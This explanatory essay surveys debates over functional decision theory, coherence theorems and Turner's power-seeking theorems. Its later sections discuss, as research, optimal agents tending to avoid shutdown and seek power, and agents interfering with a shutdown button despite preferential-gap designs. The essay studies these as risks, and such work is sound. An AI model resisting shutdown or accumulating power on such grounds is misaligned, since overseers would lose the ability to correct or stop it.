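Two calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither causes the other's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both answers as "subjunctively dependent" on the same function. An agent and a good predictor are related in a similar way, because the predictor's model of the agent has to reach the same decision as the agent. When an FDT agent imagines deciding differently, it therefore imagines the prediction changing too, but not things that merely correlate with its decision.

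Let Fₓ be the variable in the agent's model of the world that stands for FDT's own output on the observation *x*, and let V be the utility of the outcome. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximizes

E[V | do(Fₓ = *a*)].

The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable to a value and recalculates only what depends on it, according to a graph supplied with the model. Causal decision theory sets the physical act instead and maximizes E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]. Evidential decision theory leaves out the "do" and maximizes E[V | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*]. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that selects a whole policy, as the corrected form of updateless decision theory (UDT) does.

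FDT differs from both rivals in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if it predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full.

| | Take only B | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Causal and evidential theories | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
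| FDT | $990,010 | $11,000 |

In the first row, the box is full whatever the agent does. In the second, the observation only determines which variable the agent sets. If FDT's output on seeing a full box is "take only B", there is a 99 percent chance that the box is full and the agent gets $1,000,000. Otherwise the box is empty, and the agent takes both and gets $1,000. If the output is "take both", there is a 99 percent chance of an empty box and $1,000, and a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000. So the FDT agent takes only B and gives up the $1,000 it can see, because agents that choose this way usually find the million in B.

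### What Yudkowsky and Soares claimed

They claimed that FDT does better than causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and better than evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. It does better than both in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the traveller is going to pay $1,000 on reaching town. Once in town, a causal or evidential agent has no reason to pay, so the driver leaves it behind.

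Yudkowsky and Soares's broadest claim was that FDT appears superior in every "fair" dilemma, meaning one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma. They suggested that FDT may be the correct theory of rational choice. They also claimed that FDT agents never expect new information to hurt them, don't need to bind themselves in advance and, as far as anyone knew, would not want to switch to another theory in fair problems. They held that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce applies to FDT as well as to its rivals.

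They acknowledged two large gaps. Nobody had a method for inferring the graph of subjunctive dependence from observation, as Pearl had for causal graphs, or a formal definition of fairness. For example, an FDT agent always loses a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent. This game seems unfair, but they didn't know how to construct an equivalent game for another theory in a principled way. The claim about all fair dilemmas therefore rested on a list of examples.

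Both arXiv versions of the paper contain the same two arithmetic slips, neither of which affects the argument. One gives the evidential agent's expected reward for taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem as $999,000 instead of $990,000. The other is in an example where a blackmailer demands $1,000 only from victims predicted to pay, and causes $1,000,000 in damage if they refuse. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability *e*, a victim who always refuses loses an average of *e* × $1,000,000, so paying is better only if *e* is above 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares have the FDT agent pay when *e* is 0.011 percent, although refusing then costs only $110 on average.

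### The referee's report

The referee, Wolfgang Schwarz, wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that he had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the manuscript because it still had serious problems after one round of revisions. Schwarz did not name the journal, but noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 percent of submissions. He thought the paper made a significant point and could probably have been published after several more rounds. In his account, the editors rejected it mainly because it was not clear and accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders.

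The manuscript seems to have differed from the arXiv text. Schwarz quotes a sentence from the manuscript, that FDT "performs at least as well as" the other two theories in fair dilemmas. The arXiv paper's claim about fairness appears in two forms, and neither contains this sentence.

Schwarz separated his reasons for not recommending publication from his reasons for thinking FDT wrong, since referees often recommend papers that do not convince them. His first complaint was that the manuscript was inconsistent about whether an FDT agent asks what would happen if it took one box or what would happen if FDT's output were "take one box". These questions can have different answers. Someone looking at an empty box would ordinarily say that taking only that box would yield nothing, but if FDT's output had been different, the predictor might have filled it.

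This affects the claim about Joyce's theorem, which derives the maximization of expected utility from conditions on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz identified two of these conditions that FDT appears to break. The first is that an agent supposing it performs an act must become certain that it does. But in the transparent-box example, supposing that FDT's output is "take only B" leaves a 1 percent chance that the agent sees an empty box and takes both. The second is that the agent's beliefs must remain a coherent probability function. But FDT has only one output on a given input, so an agent considering any other output has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. If it is still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, those axioms imply that the supposition is false.

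Treating outputs rather than acts as the agent's options might repair the first failure. The second is harder to repair, because doing so requires a theory of how to reason from a false mathematical assumption without accepting everything that follows from it. Schwarz had not ruled out a representation theorem for FDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not borrow Joyce's by pointing to the similarity between their formula and his.

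Schwarz also asked how such an assumption is supposed to work. Mathematicians who suppose that there is a largest prime derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the assumption about FDT works the same way, and FDT in fact takes one box, then supposing that it takes two would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million. The false conditionals in the five-and-ten problem had raised much the same difficulty on LessWrong years earlier. Schwarz also raised a less familiar question, whether an agent that supposes a different output for one problem may hold FDT's outputs for other problems fixed. If not, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of its advantages in another.

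The remaining complaints concerned scholarship. The manuscript did not mention Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, although both closely resemble FDT. The arXiv paper cites a later article by Gauthier but neither of these works. Schwarz also objected that the manuscript discussed only Pearl's version of causal decision theory in any detail. He added that it treated the supposed failures of FDT's rivals as agreed, when defenders of those theories would dispute them. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an evidential agent who is certain that it will take $1 instead of $100 must take the $1. In the arXiv paper, this follows from their stipulation that the agent ignores actions with probability zero, but an evidential theorist need not accept that stipulation.

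### Schwarz's case against the theory

Suppose a blackmailer can ruin someone who refuses to pay $1, and the victim will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thought it insane not to pay. Under FDT, the victim should refuse if the blackmailer predicts well enough, because people who refuse are less likely to be threatened, but this victim has already been threatened. Schwarz conceded that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

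Schwarz also questioned whether FDT agents do better. A causal agent does better once the threat has arrived, whereas an FDT agent does better if one also counts the threats it never receives. But one case seems to favour the causal agent even on the second measure. Someone is deciding whether to have a child, which would make their life miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. They would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore tells them to have the child, which leaves them worse off than a causal agent, who would not have one.

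Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and the father's choice matches FDT's output 95 percent of the time. Under FDT, having a child is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 and not having one is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the FDT agent has a child and is miserable. A causal agent with the same father already exists, so it has no child and gets the happy life worth 100. But if each agent's father followed the same theory as the agent, the ranking could reverse. Causal fathers would usually have no children, so causal agents, counting those never born, would average 5, against 9.5 for FDT agents. Schwarz's example holds the father fixed, which a defender of FDT would call an unfair comparison, and the paper has no definition of fairness that would settle this.

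As an alternative, Schwarz proposed changing what agents care about. An agent that follows causal decision theory but has enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay, and one that cared about its twin's prison sentence would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. This might be a good way to build a successful agent, but it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares's question about agents whose preferences are already given.

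LessWrong readers discussed the report in January 2019 in the thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. Several dismissed the blackmail example as logically impossible, because nobody would blackmail an agent known to refuse. Others pointed out that Schwarz was discussing fallible blackmailers, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had applied their own argument to them too. Schwarz confirmed under the blog post that the predictors in all of the examples could make mistakes.

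A user called dxu gave a more careful defence. If someone pays you $500 because they predict that you would beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the payment depends on a game that nobody plays. Similarly, dxu argued, a person who seems to be facing a blackmailer may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. By refusing, that hypothetical person makes it unlikely that the real person ever receives a threat.

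One reader replied that if predictions contain conscious people, causal decision theory may also recommend refusing, since the simulated refusal causes the blackmailer to leave the real victim alone. If predictions don't contain conscious people, the victim would have to doubt their own existence. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for neither view, so philosophers could hardly be blamed for missing them. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. dxu's defence explains why a policy of refusing leads to better outcomes, but a person who has received the threat and is certain of being real can accept that explanation and still ask why it should determine this choice.

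### A bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a longer set of objections, on LessWrong after Carl Shulman suggested an informal attempt to understand the disagreement. In the best-known objection, an agent chooses between two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there after running a simulation and predicting that the agent would take the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is the last person in the universe.

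FDT recommends the left-hand box. An agent with a policy of going left almost always finds no bomb and saves $100. It burns with probability 10⁻²⁴, so the policy is the better bet unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill considered this verdict worse than any that causal or evidential decision theory gives. The verdict violates a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will yield should choose the act that yields most.

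FDT had already broken this principle in the transparent-box problem, and commenters noted that a rescued hitchhiker who pays the driver breaks it too. The bomb problem has the same structure but makes the harm of breaking the principle more vivid. A commenter who worked at MIRI offered a milder example, in which a predictor bets $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If the predictor loses, it pays only if it predicts that you would have paid after losing. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs backs out after losing, so the predictor never pays them either.

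Abram Demski replied that one should judge a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns which case it is in. On this view, an agent that sees the bomb and regrets its policy is like a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. He argued that a decision problem should explain how agents come to be in it, and that in MacAskill's problem an agent that goes left would almost never end up in the situation described.

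MacAskill had seen this criterion in Demski's comments on a draft and offered a counterexample. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches tastes both kinds and learns that they prefer hummus. Judged by their earlier beliefs, it seemed, they should still choose avocado. The counterexample fails because, even by those earlier beliefs, tasting both and then choosing the one they like is a better policy than always choosing avocado. If they had put the chance of preferring avocado at 70 percent, always choosing it would give them the sandwich they prefer 70 percent of the time, while tasting both first would always do so.

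Another commenter noticed that MacAskill had not specified what the simulated agent sees. If the simulation saw no bomb, it would go left, and the predictor must have made its rare mistake. An agent that sees the bomb should then go right, and UDT agrees. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A purely selfish agent would still go right, because if it is a simulation its choice makes no difference to itself, and if it is real going right saves its life. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, since it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter therefore accepted that a version of MacAskill's objection works against UDT as a theory for humans, who may well be selfish in this way, but not against UDT as a design for AI.

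### When two processes compute the same function

MacAskill's deeper objection was that FDT depends on facts that may not exist. His example compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the minus sign means "negative" in both countries, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive" abroad. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which reading is correct. The same would be true of whether an agent and a predictor's simulation of it compute the same function.

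One reply was that only the relation between the machines matters. If an agent's output "two-box" always goes with its French simulation's output "deux boîtes", the agent can take account of both, whatever they mean. This answers the calculator example, but MacAskill had also pointed out that on most accounts of computation, almost any complicated physical process computes many functions under some mapping. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice of box. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must rule this out and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

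A predictor also doesn't need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. It might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill argued that FDT would treat the link between choice and prediction as mere correlation and take both boxes, although one-boxing in such problems was supposed to be FDT's main attraction. Several readers thought taking both was correct, because an English person's choice cannot change the predictor's view of the English. Demski partly shared MacAskill's concern, having seen formal relatives of FDT take both boxes too often. He treated addressing it as a requirement for a future theory of dependence.

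MacAskill also objected that if a physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor, FDT must at some point switch from taking both boxes to taking one. Demski replied that every theory of this kind has such switches, since a tiny change in value can make a different option best. This only partly answers MacAskill. When someone chooses between two hotels on price, the options are almost equally good at the point where the choice changes. But with a reliable Newcomb predictor, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if the process doesn't count as depending on the agent's function, and taking one is better by $979,000 if it does. Allowing degrees of dependence would smooth this change, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that a predictor's imperfections weaken the link, but they give no way to measure by how much.

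For these reasons, MacAskill called FDT less a new decision theory than "a promissory note". Demski answered that causal decision theory also takes its graph as given, and described FDT as an umbrella term that is vague partly by design. The comparison with causal graphs is limited, because Yudkowsky and Soares credit Pearl with a method for finding causal structure and say that FDT has no equivalent. Demski admitted that the difficulty would seem damning if any other theory could avoid it, but argued that none could, because physics is mathematics and so asking what would happen if a physical event were different is also asking about a mathematical falsehood. A commenter objected that one can change the state of a dynamical system and calculate what follows without supposing anything mathematically false. Demski later agreed and withdrew the argument.

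### What a decision theory is for

MacAskill distinguished the standard for judging a choice from the procedure for making one. In chess, checkmate is the standard of success, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Causal decision theory is, in this sense, a standard for acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly praise FDT as a procedure that makes its followers rich. MacAskill preferred to apply the causal standard to everything separately, including acts and character, so defecting against a twin can be the right act even though it is right to have a cooperative character.

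Demski rejected this separation, arguing that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best actions. An agent that uses causal decision theory would not build another one as its successor for future Newcomb problems, and Demski took this as a sign that the theory fails by its own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory would endorse. Schwarz and MacAskill can accept that a designer should build an agent that follows something like FDT and still deny that this makes each of the agent's acts rational.

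Counting money cannot settle this, because one side counts from before the predictor acts and the other from the moment of choice. Demski conceded that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not stating its standard. For a game with a single player and known probabilities, the standard can be defined exactly as choosing the policy with the highest expected utility at the start. That supports a clear claim about UDT in such games, but not Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about all fair dilemmas, since some of these involve predictors whose relation to the agent nobody can yet specify.

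### The paper that a journal accepted

Soares had meanwhile written a second paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. They presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017 (Soares and Levinstein 2017), and the Journal of Philosophy published it in 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

The title comes from a story that Yudkowsky and Soares also analyse. Death, a perfect predictor, will wait for a man tomorrow in whichever city he chooses. The man can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. A causal agent that expects to stay concludes that Death will be in Damascus and prefers to flee, but once it expects to flee, it prefers to stay. It can settle only by giving itself a 50.05 percent probability of staying, which makes both options seem worth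 $499,500. Suppose someone then offers it, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. The coin would give it a real 50 percent chance of survival, but the causal agent refuses because it calculates that it already has about that chance. An FDT agent buys the coin if it is offered, and otherwise stays and saves the $1,000. Schwarz replied to similar examples that most causal decision theorists would not accept that their theory gets such cases wrong.

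The accepted paper claimed less, at least in its abstract. The 2017 version called the counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory "fatal", while the published version says only that both theories face counterexamples. Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a solution to both sets of counterexamples and make no general claim about every fair dilemma. MIRI's 2017 announcement was bolder, stating that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case the paper considered. None of this settles how to measure performance, the question Schwarz had raised about the other manuscript.

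The main gap also remained. According to the 2017 abstract, a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. MacAskill read a revised version before writing his critique and still raised both points. The published theory relies on the same notion of subjunctive dependence. The paper's acceptance shows that a leading philosophy journal was willing to publish a defence of FDT with this gap, but not that the referees considered the gap closed.

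### Later exchanges, and what each kind of reader found

The tiling results for UDT in the 2025 paper *Understanding Trust* bear on the claim that FDT agents would want to keep their theory, but they do not supply the missing account of dependence. Informal argument also continued in posts linking to MacAskill's critique, including *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026). The second scored −13 on LessWrong and 7 on the Effective Altruism Forum. A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, scored 61. If FDT is a theory of which commitments to make, much of its disagreement with causal decision theory about single acts disappears, as MacAskill had suggested.

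Forum readers had known since at least the five-and-ten problem that they lacked a theory of false mathematical suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this in their paper. Schwarz pointed out a consequence they had missed, which was that they could not simply borrow Joyce's theorem without such a theory. He also noticed that FDT's question came in two versions and that earlier philosophers had held similar views. These problems were specific to the paper, and listing them took a reader who had a duty to go through it and knew the literature it cited.

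The forum was better at working on the theory itself. Within one thread, readers pointed out the ambiguity in the bomb problem, refuted the sandwich example, identified a kind of selfishness that UDT cannot represent and got Demski to withdraw an argument. Much of this was possible because MacAskill and Demski answered each other's points in public, which a confidential report does not allow. But forum readers check only what they choose to discuss. When a LessWrong user, ESRogs (2017), posted a link to *Functional Decision Theory* in the month it appeared, the only comment was the poster's own link to MIRI's announcement.

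## Coherence and power-seeking theorems cited for more than they prove, from 2019

Under causal, evidential and functional decision theory, an agent should maximize expected utility, and the theories differ only in how to calculate it. Writers on AI risk have often cited "coherence theorems" to argue that anyone could exploit an agent that does not maximize expected utility, so a sufficiently advanced machine will maximize it. According to another group of theorems, most such machines would keep their options open. The mathematics has mostly held up in both cases, and the disputes have been about what it shows.

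### What the utility theorem assumes

The best-known of the cited theorems is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which yield different outcomes with known probabilities. An agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
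- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a chance *p* of X to the same chance of Y, when both lotteries otherwise give Z.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another mixture is worse.

None of these conditions is about exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the other theorems that writers on AI had cited and found that none supports the claim either. Leonard Savage's theorem is of the same type as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve exploitation, because they show how to sell an agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But they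 apply to agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability or change in the wrong way, and they place no conditions on preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The theorem shows that an agent's policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

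Thornley traced the stronger claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that an agent without cyclic preferences must rank all its options.

### Cycles and gaps

A trader can exploit an agent with cyclic preferences through what economists call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with tea and pays a cent to swap it for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. It now has the tea it started with and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the process until the agent's money runs out.

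An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. In Thornley's example, an agent prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album to the other. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference, it has a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. If it has to choose anyway, it can choose arbitrarily.

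The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book on money pumps. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar.

1. A trader offers the album in exchange for both. The agent does not prefer what it has, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers the egg, without the dollar, in exchange for the album. The agent does not prefer the album, so it may accept again.

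The agent is now a dollar poorer, but its preferences allowed these trades without requiring them. Thornley proposed that the agent never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent remembers at the second step that it gave up the egg and the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it does not prefer the egg to the album.

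Thornley also argued that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A, leaving C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A. An agent that foresaw that both remaining options would be worse than A would not have turned down A.

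The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that received the album as a gift may swap it for the egg, but the rule forbids that swap if the agent gave up the egg and a dollar to get the album. A theory that describes an agent only by its current possessions cannot represent this difference, though depending on history is not in itself a defect.

### The exchange with Shah

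Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley with a short theorem. Let A(*w*, *w*′) be the amount an agent would pay to move from world *w* to world *w*′, with a negative amount if it would demand payment. Suppose the agent can't be money-pumped, meaning that no round trip through the worlds makes it pay a positive total. Then if A(*w*₁, *w*₂) and A(*w*₂, *w*₃) are both positive, A(*w*₃, *w*₁) must be negative, because otherwise the agent would pay a positive total to go from *w*₁ to *w*₂ to *w*₃ and back.

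This theorem draws a conclusion about an agent's preferences from the premise that the agent cannot be exploited. But Thornley answered that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility requires far more. An agent might pay $1 to move from *w*₁ to *w*₂ and $1 to move from *w*₂ to *w*₃, yet demand $5 for any other move. Nobody can profit by leading this agent in a circle, because it charges $5 at least once for every two $1 payments it makes. Yet it will not pay to go directly from *w*₁ to *w*₃. Shah thought the theorem implicitly assumed completeness, but this agent need not rank *w*₁ and *w*₃, since it demands payment to move between them in either direction.

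The disagreement then narrowed. Shah accepted that no theorem met Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem, but called the definition weird. It required that avoiding dominated strategies by itself imply expected utility maximization. Thornley accepted that the claim would be correct for an agent known to have complete and transitive preferences. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had been mistaken. Shah argued that nobody should expect an English summary to list every assumption of a theorem. Thornley replied that a few extra words would have been enough, and that writers who understood the point would not have cited Cox's theorem, which is about beliefs.

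The quotations in Thornley's appendix give each side some support. One loosely describes coherence theorems as saying that agents that avoid some kind of self-defeating behaviour have some kind of consistency, and Shah's theorem fits that description. Others state outright that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility, which is an overclaim. Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title straightforwardly wrong and said that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. But completeness is a doubtful assumption, and a theorem that assumes it cannot justify it, so anyone relying on the theorem needs a separate argument for completeness.

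Shah's more general objection, which Thornley shared, was that coherence arguments do not show that an agent must have preferences about the world. Anyone worried about goal-directed machines must therefore argue separately that machines will have goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended a weaker reading, on which coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents towards consistency. Thornley's post does not refute that reading, because such a pressure need not lead all the way to expected utility maximization.

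### Subagents that make a deal

In 2019, John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences with the example of an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. The agent never trades one for the other, so nobody can exploit it, but no utility function over toppings describes its preferences. Wentworth suggested thinking of such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with a veto.

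Wentworth withdrew this defence four years later. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) credited Nate Soares with the argument that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, because the subagents could do better by their own standards if they made a contract in advance.

For example, suppose an agent has two subagents, one scoring options on comfort and the other on savings, and each vetoes any trade that lowers its score. A coin toss decides which trade the agent is offered. The heads trade adds 10 to comfort and takes 1 from savings, while the tails trade adds 10 to savings and takes 1 from comfort. Whichever trade comes up, one subagent vetoes it. If both subagents had agreed before the toss to accept either trade, each score would have risen by 4.5 on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent would therefore tend to commit itself to more complete preferences.

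In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen called the claim about dominated strategies false and proved theorems against it. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, taking into account everything it could have done. Under this choice rule, no other sequence of actions would predictably have left the agent better off by its own standards, however large the decision tree. Before the toss in the coin example, such an agent would prefer the plan of accepting both trades, and it would then carry out that plan without needing a contract or a change in its preferences.

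It also would not have to settle how much comfort is worth in savings. A utility maximizer would accept both trades under any weighting in which neither score counts more than ten times as much as the other, so the agent's choice rules out extreme weightings but leaves a wide range of others. Wentworth and Lorell were right that vetoing each trade separately wastes opportunities, but incomplete preferences do not require an agent to evaluate trades separately.

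The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hoped to use preferential gaps to build machines that accept shutdown. Like Armstrong's utility indifference, the proposal aims to make an agent not care whether someone presses the shutdown button. Exact indifference is fragile because the slightest improvement to either outcome gives the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press. With a preferential gap between early shutdown and running for longer, the agent would still have no preference after a small improvement to either.

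The proposal would fail if the agent gradually filled in the gaps in its preferences as it made choices, which the participants call trammelling. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that Petersen had redefined the word, and that an agent that picks a plan at the start merely does all its trammelling at once. Petersen's theorems do not remove this worry, because an agent can be safe from exploitation and still follow a plan under which it interferes with the button.

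Later defenders of completeness have made narrower claims. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world without chance in which only the state at a final time has value. If a policy in that world steers towards A from one starting point and B from another, although it could reach either from both, it cannot be maximizing any values that rank A and B differently. In forum discussions, another defender argued only that one can usually replace a capable agent that has incomplete preferences with a similarly capable one whose preferences are complete, and often simpler. That may be a reason to expect complete preferences, but it is a claim about what people or training processes are likely to build.

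Philosophers have also studied how agents with gaps in their preferences should choose under uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin lands, the agent does not prefer the contents of the left-hand box to those of the other, so one principle lets it take either. Another principle requires it to take the left-hand box, because that box offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argued for the second principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. If they are right, an agent with gaps has less freedom when it chooses between gambles than when it knows what it will get.

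### Power as the ability to achieve goals

Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, tried to prove a version of this claim, known as the instrumental convergence thesis.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modelled the world as a finite Markov decision process. The world is in one of finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as one now.

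Let V*(*s*, γ) be the total discounted reward an agent would collect from state *s* if it acted optimally for a reward function R. The power of a state is the average of this value over many possible reward functions, with an adjustment:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

The adjustment subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

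An example from Turner's explanatory post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, has three possible endings. The agent can take candy and have it forever, or it can wait and then choose between chocolate forever and a hug forever. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After taking candy, the agent has no choices left, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. After waiting, it can pick the better of two endings, so its power is 2/3.

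Waiting is the optimal first move with probability 1/2 + γ/6. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either move. One that cares almost entirely about the distant future waits in about two cases out of three, because waiting leads to two of the three endings.

The final version of the theorem replaces random rewards with symmetry. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states places the second set inside the first. For example, swapping "candy" with "chocolate" puts the only ending available after candy among the two available after waiting. "Most" then means most rearrangements of any starting rewards. If the endings are worth 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign these values to candy, chocolate and hug. Candy is best in two of them, and a far-sighted agent should wait in the other four.

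*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simplified statement of the theorem. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, and the agent can reach neither set of states in any other way, then at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for every discount rate. A related result for far-sighted agents compares only where they can end up. If shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, and there are many other endings, most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

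### From "provably" to "often"

The preprint first appeared in December 2019 as "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power". Its main theorem on power divided a state's power among the paths leading away from it. If one set of paths contributed 100 times as much power as another, an optimal agent was at least 50 times as likely to take it, assuming uniformly random rewards. The first version concluded that the far-sighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world would be "malign".

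Shah and Vanessa Kosoy soon noticed a problem with Turner's interpretation. A path's contribution to power is the probability that the path is optimal, multiplied by the average reward it earns when it is. That average always lies between 1/2 and 1, so a path that contributes 100 times as much as another is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. The theorem was true but nearly circular, because one must already know the probabilities to work out the contributions.

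In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner acknowledged the mistake and gave an example that Shah had suggested. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career or on to college. Trade school offers more power than college because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the student should go straight to college two times out of three, so optimal agents do not always head for the most powerful state. The example also shows why the later theorem requires separate sets of states, because the student can reach college both directly and through trade school.

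Turner still hoped to prove that agents tend to seek more control from wherever they start. A year later, in *2019 Review Rewrite*, Turner reported that this was not true in general either. In the counterexample, one move leads to a state with no further choices and another leads to a state with one. Turner wrote that, with a discount rate of 0.12 and rewards that are more often high than low, the move that leaves no further choices is optimal about 91 percent of the time.

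That number cannot be right if the two moves lead directly to different states with independent rewards. At a discount rate of 0.12, all later rewards together can shift the comparison by at most 0.14, so the two immediate rewards usually decide which move is optimal, and the probability cannot exceed about 66 percent. The general point still holds, because there is a counterexample with a smaller margin. If one move leads to a state that repeats forever, and the other leads through two states before a choice of two endings, then with the same rewards and discount rate, the move that offers no later choice is optimal about 51 percent of the time.

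The claims changed as follows.

| Version | Main claim about power | Assumption about rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, December 2019 | Paths that contribute much more power are more likely to be optimal | Independent and identically distributed across states |
| Revision of late 2020 | Seeking power is more likely to be optimal under stated conditions | The same |
| Conference paper, 2021 | Certain symmetries make optimal policies tend to seek power | None about independence; "most" refers to rearrangements |

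Turner also changed the title of the forum post. The original title described seeking power as "provably" instrumentally convergent, and the revised titles use "often" instead. Andrew Critch, who became a co-author of the paper, asked what was supposed to be converging, since optimal policies do not approach anything. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental" for a time, but the current title uses "convergently" again.

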